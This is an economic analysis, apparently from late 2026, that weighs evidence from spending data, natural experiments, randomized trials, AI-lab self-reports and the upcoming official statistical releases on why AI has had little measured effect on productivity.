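The fall is hard to interpret too. If use were spread evenly over the week, 14.3% of tokens would fall on Sunday. Assuming some use was spread evenly and the rest followed card spending, the even part was about 42% of the total in late 2025 and zero by the third quarter of 2026. Firms are unlikely to have abandoned that much automation in less than a year. A simpler explanation is that many early users were enthusiasts who worked weekends and ordinary office workers have since joined them.

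Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by whether people collaborate with it or delegate to it. To be good evidence that Claude has crossed a reliability threshold, a jump in delegation should affect one kind of task, come soon after a model release, and occur among people who already used Claude. A rise in the overall share of delegated conversations might only mean that new users do different work.

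The index's task categories can also obscure which occupations use AI. Bick and colleagues compare their survey with chat data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four measures have a correlation above 0.4. Software that classifies chats usually has no information about the user's job, so it may label both a lawyer's contract and a scientist's report as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall into one editing category, though only 2.4% of workers have a job that officially includes that task. Lawyers could therefore start delegating much more to AI without the index recording it as legal work.

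The closest thing to a sudden rise in AI spending is in customer support. Of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, support teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, when engineering's share was 72%. A reliability threshold could plausibly appear in support, because many questions are simple and a firm can pass the rest to a person. If we give such a fast rise a 30% chance under a reliability threshold and a 15% chance under slow adoption, it favors the threshold by a factor of 2. That factor may be too high, because prices were falling at the same time and a few big customers could account for much of the rise.

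Other releases haven't had such a clear effect. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) links the rapid rise in adoption during 2025 to a big improvement in models, but adoption had stalled at 45% by November. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) describes adoption of Anthropic's Fable 5 as mediocre, even though it completed nearly twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as its predecessor. Firms may have judged the model still too unreliable or too expensive for the extra work.

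People at firms that use AI successfully tend to describe reorganization more than sudden gains. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces to suit AI. This supports slow adoption as an explanation for AI's small measured impact, although Anthropic sells Claude and the sample leaves out firms that never used it.

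### What spending and revenue prove

Spending is better evidence than a survey answer, because a firm that pays for AI presumably expects it to be worth at least the price, but how much this proves depends on the amount. In October, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI. If an employee costs $7,500 a month, AI pays for itself by saving 0.2% of their time, or about 21 minutes a month. The median firm could therefore be right to buy AI even if its output doesn't visibly change.

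The top 1% of firms spent $10,200 per employee per month on AI. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put an earlier figure of $7,449 at less than half an engineer's monthly salary. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month, AI has to add about two thirds of an engineer's value per employee to be worth buying. Firms that keep paying this much must think AI does a lot of work, which is substantial evidence against the claim that its programming ability is overstated.

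But there are few of these firms. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers, and that they are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If such firms employed 1% of US workers and AI raised their output by half, national output would rise by only 0.5%. AI use is even heavier inside the AI labs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked in August.

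Most firms don't use AI enough to produce large gains, so statisticians are unlikely to be missing such gains across the economy. If we give this concentration of use a 20% chance under measurement failure and a 60% chance under slow adoption, it favors slow adoption by 3 to 1. Measurement failure remains plausible for software, where use is heavy and statisticians often value in-house work at cost.

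Households are a partial exception. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives US consumers $172 billion a year of value beyond what they pay for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The increase equals about 0.2% of GDP, though GDP excludes this kind of benefit by design.

AI suppliers' revenue has grown rapidly. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the revenue it added fell from roughly $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

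Even this much revenue is compatible with a small effect on productivity. Anthropic's sales of $17 billion a quarter equal $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of the $30 trillion US economy. If all those sales were to American firms and AI were worth twice its price to them, their gain after paying for it would also be about 0.2% of the economy. Including OpenAI and other suppliers would raise this estimate, and excluding sales to consumers and foreign buyers would lower it.

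Revenue can also overstate how much value buyers get:

- **Experiments.** A firm may pay for a trial without knowing whether AI will help. A growing supplier always has many new customers, so trials could make up a lot of its revenue.
- **Subsidies.** A startup may spend its investors' money on AI before it has shown that the spending pays. Suppliers can also charge less than their costs. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, only about 3% of revenue, so its prices nearly covered its operating costs on average.
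- **Sales between AI firms.** If a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool, and the tool's maker pays $80 of that to an AI lab, the two companies report $180 of revenue. The final customer has spent only $100.

Double counting also affects official figures. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output, but gross output includes both the $100 and the $80. GDP avoids this by subtracting what firms buy from one another.

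### Renewals

A change in the adoption rate is net of cancellations, so it doesn't show how many firms stopped paying. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by 1 percentage point in October. That could mean that 1% of customers started paying and none stopped, or that 6% started and 5% stopped. The second would be much stronger evidence that AI disappoints its buyers.

A supplier could show which it was by following the customers it had a year ago:

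customer retention = last year's customers who still pay ÷ all of last year's customers

revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now ÷ what they paid then

Suppose 100 firms each spent $1,000 a month on AI a year ago, and 80 of them remain and now spend $2,000 each. Customer retention is 80%, but revenue retention is 160%. A fifth of the firms found AI not worth the money, and the others found more work for it. Overstated capability would be supported as an explanation if most customers had left and the rest spent no more than before, while slow adoption would be supported if nearly all had stayed and spent a little more every quarter.

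A firm that cancels an AI subscription may have switched to another AI product rather than given up on AI. Google began including its Gemini chatbot in its office software by default, and Microsoft made some Copilot features free for businesses. The Information suggests that such offers may lead firms to cancel subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude. Renewals, on the other hand, can overstate use, because a firm may renew a contract for 1,000 employees when only 100 of them use it. Active use per worker, reported separately for each year's new customers, would help with both problems.

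### How falling prices complicate the reading

Spending is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, so use can grow fast while spending stays flat. In Ramp's data, the average price of a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by about September. At the lower price, a firm that spent the same amount as in March would be using 69% more tokens (1 ÷ 0.59 = 1.69).

Kharazian's November update reports that token prices fell a further 21% in a month. In October, spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If prices fell equally at both, their customers used nearly 30% more tokens. Anthropic's slower revenue growth could therefore be partly due to lower prices rather than weaker demand.

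Ramp's average price also falls when firms choose cheaper models, so we can't treat this as a 30% response to a 21% price cut. If a firm moves half its tokens from a model that costs $2 per million to one that costs $0.50, its average price drops by 37.5% even though neither model got cheaper. Ramp reports that some businesses now make a standard model the default because it does the job for less.

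The number of tokens isn't a good measure of work either. Soto and colleagues note that a more capable model may cost more per token but use fewer of them. Suppose an old model needs 10 million tokens at $1 per million to finish a task, and a new one needs 2 million at $3. Token use falls by 80% for the same work, and the task costs $6 instead of $10 even though the price per token has tripled. Buyers care about the price of a finished task, including the cost of failed attempts.

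A cleaner test would be a large price cut on a model that otherwise stays the same. If the model can't do the work, a lower price should bring a few more trials but little lasting use. If the model is too unreliable, use should also rise little where people have to check the results. When running the model costs $2 and checking costs $8, halving the price of tokens only reduces the total from $10 to $9. Use should rise more where software can check the results, because firms can then afford to have the model retry until its output passes.

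If slow adoption explains AI's small measured impact, firms that have already reorganized to use AI should start using it more soon after a price cut, while newer users should take longer to find more work for the model. Comparing how the two groups respond to the same cut would also show whether experience matters when everyone has the same technology.

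## Finding natural experiments that isolate one explanation

An AI price cut reaches every customer at once, so it is hard to know what they would have done without it. In a natural experiment, access to AI changes for some people or firms and not others, for reasons unrelated to how well they perform. Those whose access didn't change show roughly what would have happened anyway.

The best settings also rule out one of the four explanations in advance. New firms have no old processes to redesign, and direct counts of finished work don't depend on price indexes. If a firm has to use the same model for a year, better models can't explain any improvement during that year.

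### How the comparison works

Suppose an insurer gives AI to its claims staff in Denver but not in Omaha, and counts the claims each worker settles in a month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver (gets AI) | 100 | 112 | +12 |
| Omaha (no AI) | 90 | 95 | +5 |

effect of access = (112 − 100) − (95 − 90) = 7 claims

Denver improved by 12 with AI and Omaha improved by 5 without it, so the estimated effect of AI is 7. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Its main assumption, known as parallel trends, is that Denver would also have improved by 5 without AI. If Omaha improved by only 5 because several of its best adjusters retired that year, and both offices would otherwise have improved by 9, the true effect of AI is only 3.

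Nobody can observe what Denver would have done without AI, but researchers can check whether the two offices' results moved together in earlier years. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a date when nothing happened and should find roughly no effect. The offices also must not affect each other. If Denver's staff use the time AI saves them to take over Omaha's hardest claims, Omaha improves too and the estimate is too low.

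The 7 claims are an average over everyone in Denver, including people who ignore the AI. If only half the people there use it and the rest gain nothing, users settle an average of 14 more claims each.

The comparison is much weaker when firms choose whether to adopt. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, counts a US bank as an adopter if it mentions generative AI in its regulatory filings, and estimates that adoption cut return on equity, a measure of profit, by 4.28 percentage points. That is far more than a bank is likely to lose by adopting generative AI. Banks that mentioned AI probably differed from the rest in other ways, and rising interest rates were hurting some banks much more than others at the time.

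### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. The decision was unrelated to how productive Italian programmers were. Researchers could compare Italians with programmers in neighboring countries using daily activity records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian developers published about 50% fewer software releases in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. But releases are rare, and the drop was the only significant result among eight comparisons (four measures for each of two groups of users). Eight independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result by luck (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34).

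The same economists replaced that paper a year later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, follow more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four workdays before the ban and four after. In simplified form, they estimate:

output of person i on day t = β × (1 if i is in Italy and the ban is on) + usual output of i + effect of day t + error

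The second term removes lasting differences between people, and the third removes anything that affected all four countries on the same day. The remaining term, β, is the effect of the ban, which was close to zero for overall output. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 4% in the share of users who did productive work on a given day to a rise of 9%. During the ban, users closed about a third fewer issues (bug reports and requests), while less experienced users did about 8% more work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down, or that it had been distracting them.

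*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and reaches a different answer. It follows 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and requests to merge code, by 6.4%. It also cut developers' use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4%. Novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

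Software takes weeks to design, write and test, so Bonabi and colleagues have a good argument for the longer window. But a longer window also leaves more time for something else to differ between countries. April 25, for example, is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France.

The 6.4% also seems a little high, because it is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT or who got around the ban. If AI raises a user's output by about a quarter, roughly a quarter of all developers would have had to lose access to ChatGPT to produce that average. That is a large share for a product five months old, especially since GitHub's own coding assistant still worked and Italian searches for tools to bypass the block jumped.

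Together, the two studies suggest that the chatbots of early 2023 had a small effect on programmers, between zero and 6%. The studies are weak evidence about slow adoption, because hardly any firm had reorganized around ChatGPT by then. The models are also long out of date. A similar ban today would be far more informative, since it would affect firms that have built their work around AI agents.

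Service outages are like short bans but happen more often. Researchers could compare a supplier's customers with customers of a rival whose service kept working. They should count finished work over the whole week, because staff may simply postpone tasks until the service returns. They also need to know what caused the outage, because if it was too much demand, the service failed on a day when customers were unusually busy. As firms come to depend on AI, an outage of the same length should reduce their output more each year, so repeating these estimates over time would measure how much firms rely on it.

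### Rollouts and randomized trials

When an employer introduces AI in stages, researchers can compare staff who have it with staff who don't have it yet. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied such a rollout to 5,172 customer support agents at a large software firm. According to Imas, agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained little and sometimes gave slightly worse service.

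This setting removes several explanations. The firm counted resolved issues directly, so deflators didn't matter. The assistant only suggested replies, and support agents could ignore bad ones, so it didn't have to be very reliable. The firm also didn't have to redesign its work. Even a model that is now very old produced a clear gain under these conditions, which is good evidence that AI can help with this kind of task. But if support agents make up 2% of the workforce, a 15% gain for all of them raises national output per hour by only about 0.3%.

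Cui and colleagues analyzed three randomized trials of a coding assistant with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Using the assistant raised the number of completed pull requests (proposed code changes) by 26%. This is the gain per user. If the offer of the tool had led 40% of developers to use it, for example, developers who were offered it would have completed only about 10% more pull requests than those who weren't. Developers also ran 38% more builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program), and a smaller share of those succeeded. Imas interprets this as guessing and checking, so part of the 26% may not be useful output.

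Another test comes from 2021, when GitHub's Copilot supported some programming languages but not others. A study by Yeverechyahu and colleagues, cited by Imas, found that commits (saved code changes) rose by 37% to 55%, mainly through debugging and small edits to other people's work. A commit can be a single corrected line, so this doesn't mean programmers produced that much more software.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, go further by testing people outside any firm, where no organization could slow them down. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve from home, and a random half got an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without AI, people with less education scored 0.55 standard deviations below those with more. With AI, the gap was only 0.14, and both groups did much better. But the task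 took about 20 minutes and came with all the information it required, so the experiment shares the main weakness of benchmarks.

METR's trials are the best evidence on experienced programmers, and their results changed within a year. In early 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

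METR (2026) then ran a larger trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates have wide margins of error, from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new recruits.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than it measured, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each without AI and 9 hours with it, and two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from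 120 hours to 76, a 37% cut. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, METR measures a cut of only 10%.

METR's 2025 trials are already out of date too. Still, the change between them is hard to explain if AI's capability is overstated. In under a year, the same kind of developer went from losing time with AI to probably saving it, with no change in how their projects were organized.

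### Five settings available now

Few researchers will be able to run a clean randomized trial if people refuse to work without AI. Five current situations could serve instead, although the first two are comparisons between very different firms rather than true natural experiments.

| Setting | Overstated capability | Insufficient reliability | Slow adoption | Gains the statistics miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
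| AI labs | Much more code, little more finished research | Checking AI's work holds research back | Large gains, well before other firms | Large gains in finished work, small ones in recorded output |
| New firms built around AI | No better than older rivals | Ahead only where errors are cheap or easy to catch | Ahead of older rivals | Ahead in finished work but not in recorded output |
| Early access to Mythos Preview | Few real security flaws found | Many false alarms | Quick discoveries, slow repairs | More repairs, no change in recorded output |
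| Pause on new models | Little gain, before or during the pause | Gains stall until a better model arrives | Gains keep growing with the same model | Finished work grows, recorded output doesn't |
| Forced switch from Claude | No loss of finished work | Losses where the replacement makes more errors | A temporary dip, deepest at firms that had reorganized | Finished work falls, recorded output doesn't |

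### What AI labs get from their own models

AI labs have almost no diffusion lag. Their staff understand the technology, get new models before anyone else and write software, which AI does well. If today's models can produce large gains, labs should already be seeing them.

Their use of AI is certainly extreme. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But both figures describe who does the work, and we want to know how much more gets done. Anthropic's own answers get smaller the closer they come to finished research:

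| Measure | Period | Compared with no AI or with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times |
| Code per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output | March 2026 | About 4 times |
| Company's estimate of research speed | August 2026 | Significantly faster, but not twice as fast |

The second and third figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The last comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The periods differ, so research may have sped up since August. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is also suspicious. The 8 is for a typical engineer, while the 45 is an average, which a few people generating enormous amounts of code could pull up.

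A huge increase in code can still fit with a modest increase in research speed, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when AI speeds up only part of the work:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)

If writing code took half of researchers' time and AI made coding 45 times faster, research would be 1.96 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if engineers can't read code as fast as Claude produces it.

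Some of the extra code is also for work that wasn't worth doing before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful, but the company would never have paid someone four years' salary to make them.

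Epoch AI examined code from 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool, and asked AI models to estimate how long each change would take an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. But on about three quarters of days, they produced less than 12 hours' worth. Epoch AI considers these estimates an upper bound on the time saved, though contributors may also have done work that isn't in the public code.

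METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median worker reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project barely needs one. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

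So a firm that adopts AI with almost no lag, for work that suits it, gets a large gain but less than a doubling. This is evidence against the idea that AI's capabilities are overstated, at least for software and research, but it also limits how much other firms can expect to gain by catching up with the labs. If other firms could do tasks that make up 10% of the economy's costs 1.5 times as fast, they would save a third of those costs, or about 3% of the total. That is several times the half a percent that Furman thinks AI has added so far, so slow adoption could explain much of the gap.

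The main problem is that labs have no control group. Anthropic's computing power and revenue grew along with its use of AI, and it has a commercial interest in its models looking useful. Its staff can also use far more AI than an ordinary firm would pay for. A lab could run a better test by giving a new model to half of its research teams a month early, then comparing how many planned experiments each half finishes per paid hour and per unit of computing power. METR suggests a similar test for individuals, in which some survey participants would lose access to AI for a month.

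### New firms

Many startups now build on AI from the beginning. Garry Tan of the startup accelerator Y Combinator said that a quarter of founders in its winter 2025 group generate up to 95% of their code with AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*. In METR's survey, people at startups reported larger gains than other respondents. Both findings are consistent with slow adoption as the explanation, but neither is a measure of output, and startups may attract AI enthusiasts.

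Self-selection is the main problem with this comparison, because founders who build around AI may be more skilled or may choose markets where it works well. Comparing generations of firms avoids part of the problem. Researchers could measure finished work per employee at software companies founded in 2021 and in 2025, when each is two years old, then do the same for restaurants or builders founded in those years, which AI affects much less. If the newer software companies finish 40% more work per employee than the older ones, and the newer restaurants 10% more, AI could account for about 30 percentage points of the software gain.

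As with any comparison of adopters, the data would have to include companies that failed. Revenue per employee is a poor substitute for a count of finished work, because a startup can spend investors' money to attract customers, and some of these companies sell AI themselves. Tax and payroll records could provide employment figures and show which companies failed, but researchers would have to collect counts of finished work from the companies.

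### Early access to a better model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing to help them find and fix flaws in their software. In the first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important systems, and Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to repairing them.

That early result fits the slow adoption column of the table. Finding flaws got faster immediately because AI could do it alone, while repairs depended on people, testing and release schedules. But Anthropic's count doesn't include what other organizations found over the same weeks, or the time staff took to check false reports.

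The natural comparison group is similar organizations that Anthropic left out. The comparison would be far from perfect, because Anthropic chose participants for the importance of their software, and they probably have better security teams than most. The comparison group also benefits from the program. When a participant repairs a widely used open-source library, everyone who uses that library becomes safer. Outsiders also didn't wait long for a similar model, because in June Anthropic released Fable 5, which is of the same class but has added safeguards.

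A useful dataset would record when each organization got access, when it confirmed each flaw, when it repaired it and how many staff hours that took. Organizations that applied but had to wait would make the best control group. If participants repaired no more flaws per hour than the control group at first, but repaired more after several months with the same model, that would be good evidence for a lag. None of this would appear in productivity statistics, because they don't count prevented cyberattacks.

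### The pause on new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause could hold model capability constant for firms that use only Anthropic's models. If these firms keep getting more done, they must be learning to use the models they have, which supports slow adoption as the explanation. If their progress stalls, they were probably relying on each new model to do more or make fewer mistakes.

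Three groups of firms would allow a rough split between the two. Suppose that over six months of the pause, finished work per paid hour grows by:

- 1% at firms that don't use AI
- 4% at firms that keep the same Anthropic model
- 6% at firms that switch to newer models from other suppliers

Learning and reorganizing would then account for about 3 points (4 − 1), and newer models for another 2 (6 − 4).

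An advantage of the pause is that Anthropic didn't time it to suit any customer's productivity. But most customers can buy from OpenAI or Google, and those that switch are likely to be the most ambitious. That would make newer models look better than they are. Other firms may stay because they have a long contract or a slow purchasing department, and a firm that is slow to purchase is probably slow to reorganize too.

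Timing is also a problem because Fable 5.2 came out only three weeks before the announcement. In the first few months, firms will still be discovering which tasks it can do reliably, so growth in that period could reflect either a lag or a reliability threshold that they had only just crossed. Useful evidence would come only after those months, and the pause may end before then. Anthropic can also improve the software around a model or cut the model's price without releasing a new one, so researchers would need a record of those changes as well as each firm's monthly use and output.

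A stall alone wouldn't show whether AI's capability has been overstated or its reliability is insufficient, but firms that make AI's work easier to check during the stall could help distinguish the two.

### Contractors that had to switch

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and a US appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer). Some defense contractors may have had to replace Claude for reasons unrelated to how well it worked for them. Researchers could compare these contractors, before and after the switch, with contractors that already used another supplier.

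This would measure how much better Claude is than the next best model, not how useful AI is. If the replacement is nearly as good, output will hardly change even if AI does half the work. A temporary dip in output would mean that firms had built prompts, tests and habits around one model and needed time to rebuild them. The dip should be largest at firms that had reorganized the most, and their recovery time would directly measure one part of the diffusion lag.

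Researchers may find it hard to establish when each contractor switched. Cautious contractors could have switched early, and others may have waited for the courts, especially after a California court ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional. A contractor might also drop Claude for military work and keep it everywhere else. Researchers would need each contractor's switching date, the share of its AI use that it moved and a count of finished work, such as software fixes or engineering drawings. Revenue would be a poor substitute for that count because, under a contract that pays a firm's costs plus a fee, a team that slows down can bill more hours, so its revenue may rise while it gets less done.

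## Using the data releases of 2027 to update a judgment

Few of the official statistics released in 2027 will be enough on their own to show which of the four explanations is right. But they come out on a schedule, so a reader can decide beforehand how probable each result would be under each explanation. A reader who does this, and allows for errors in the early figures, can use the releases to update the odds of each explanation.

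### What comes out when

The GDP and profit dates below come from BEA's *Release Schedule*. Newsquawk reports that BLS will publish the final payroll benchmark with the January jobs report, which Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists for February 5. "Expected" means the timing is based on earlier years, including the pattern in BLS's *Schedule of Releases and Revisions for Productivity Program*.

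| Release | Date in 2027 | Period covered | Typical revision | What it can help separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, first estimate | January 28, April 29, July 29, October 28 | Previous quarter | Up to about a point recently | Very little, since it mixes building AI with using it |
| Output per hour | Expected early February, May, August and November; revised a month later | Previous quarter | 0.3 to 1 point recently | Very little on its own |
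| San Francisco Fed TFP | Expected February, May, August and November | Previous quarter | Past years can change too | Reliability or slow adoption from the other two, but only over several years |
| Payroll benchmark | February 5 | Jobs in March 2026 and later months | About 0.2% of jobs | Nothing directly, but it changes hours and therefore productivity |
| National TFP | Expected March | 2026 | A few tenths of a point | Same as the San Francisco Fed series |
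| Corporate profits | March 31, May 27, August 25, November 24 | Previous quarter | Largest in the annual update | Little, since all four explanations allow flat profits |
| Annual reports of newly listed AI companies | By about March 31 | 2026 | Rare | Overstated capability from the rest, if they report spending by existing customers |
| Occupational wages | Expected spring | May 2026 | Rare | Reliability, if pay rises for people who check AI's work |
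| BEA's annual update | Expected September 30 | About the past five years | 0.4 points for early 2026 | Missed gains from overstated capability, if price indexes improve |
| Industry TFP | Expected November | 2026 | Changes with later releases | Reliability or slow adoption from overstated capability |
| AI use (BTOS) | Every two weeks | Past two weeks | Small, but wording changes matter | Little, since it mostly shows breadth of use |
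| Job openings | Monthly | About two months earlier | Often large | Overstated capability from the rest, but only alongside counts of finished work |

National TFP is expected in March because BLS scheduled the 2026 release for March 19, according to its *Newsroom* page. Industry TFP is expected in November because BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* came out on November 20. BEA's calendar also lists data on production by industry for April, without a day. It doesn't list an annual update, but the 2026 update came out on September 30, and BEA has scheduled its second-quarter revision for September 30, 2027.

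A newly listed US company whose financial year ends in December normally has 90 days to file its annual report. Its quarterly reports come sooner, but auditors don't fully audit them. BLS estimates of occupational wages are also slow to show changes, because they combine three years of survey responses.

These dates can slip when government funding lapses. BLS published its first productivity estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 on March 5, 2026, about a month later than the equivalent release a year earlier. According to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), the January 2026 jobs report came out on February 11, not in the first week of the month.

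BLS will revise third-quarter productivity on December 8, before the 2027 releases begin. BEA has already revised GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the whole revision came from nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, productivity growth would rise by about 1.2 points, from 3.6% to 4.8%. Anyone who has seen the GDP figure should already expect a rise, so the rise should not change their view of AI.

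### How much the figures change

An error in output growth carries over almost fully to productivity growth. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. Used Car News reported that BLS lowered this to 1.8% because it cut output growth from 2.6% to 1.5% and did not revise hours. Revisions can also raise the estimate, as when productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 went from 4.9% to 5.2%, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*.

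BEA revises GDP growth by similar amounts. Its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5%. Two months later, its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* put it at 2.2% and also raised the estimate for the first quarter from 2.1% to 2.5%.

Monthly job figures get more attention than they deserve in judging AI's economic impact. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters expected a gain of 92,000. But Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reports that the average revision between the first and third estimates in 2025 was 53,000 jobs, up or down, so the final number could well be positive. A revision of that size hardly affects measured productivity, because 53,000 jobs are only about 0.03% of employment.

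The benchmark revision, a yearly correction based on unemployment insurance records, matters more. It averages about 0.2% of jobs, but BLS's preliminary estimate for March 2025 was a cut of 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%. If a benchmark lowers hours by 0.5% and output stays the same, the level of productivity rises by 0.5%, which is as much as Furman thinks AI has added since 2019. Part of that rise could be an error, because the insurance records leave out many unauthorized immigrants.

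BEA's annual update can change several years at once. The 2026 update covered the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026 and added tax records and larger business surveys, as BEA (2026) explains. BEA also changed how it adjusts consumer spending for inflation in three categories that are all exposed to AI:

- **Software.** BEA replaced the consumer price index for software with a mix of that index and producer prices for games and hosting.
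- **Legal services.** BEA dropped a consumer price index that had become erratic, and now uses the producer prices of selected legal services.
- **Portfolio management.** BEA used to divide spending by a price index. It now estimates the quantity of services from employment in the industry.

The change in how BEA measures portfolio management nearly guarantees that the statistics will miss AI's gains there, much as they can in government services. If an investment firm uses AI to serve the same clients with a tenth fewer staff, its recorded output also falls by a tenth. BEA made the switch to better reflect when and how much people use these services, and it affects only one category of spending. But flat productivity in that category would not show that AI is useless to fund managers.

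A sudden change in prices for software or legal services after September 2026 may come from the new method rather than from AI. A fair comparison would use the revised series for both the earlier and later years.

### New official statistics on AI

In June 2026, senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young introduced the AI DATA Act, in full the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026). It would require:

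- a monthly survey of job openings, hiring and separations by industry, occupation and area
- a household survey of how people spend their time, with questions about digital tools at work
- surveys that follow the same people for years, with a new group every ten years
- quarterly figures from BTOS on AI use and on related changes in hiring and operations
- an annual report that combines these sources

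The occupation data would probably help most. The current job openings survey reports by industry, so a fall in openings at insurers could mean fewer openings for claims clerks or for building managers. The time-use survey could help too, because experts quoted in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) think the biggest change may be in what people do at work, which job counts would miss. But the bill doesn't require counts of finished work, which the existing hiring studies also lack.

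The bill seems unlikely to produce data in 2027. LegiList's *S 4742* (2026) lists its referral to a Senate committee in June as the latest action. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it in December. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. That may help the bill, whose lead sponsor is a Democrat, although the AI proposals in that report are about testing, consumer protection and liability.

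A rival House bill, the AWARE Act, would require BLS to collect data on AI's effects on hiring, vacancies, wages and hours. A House committee approved it by 19 votes to 14 in June, with one Democrat in favor, according to CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*. BLS would have 18 months to start, so collection might not begin until mid-2028 even if the bill became law in January 2027.

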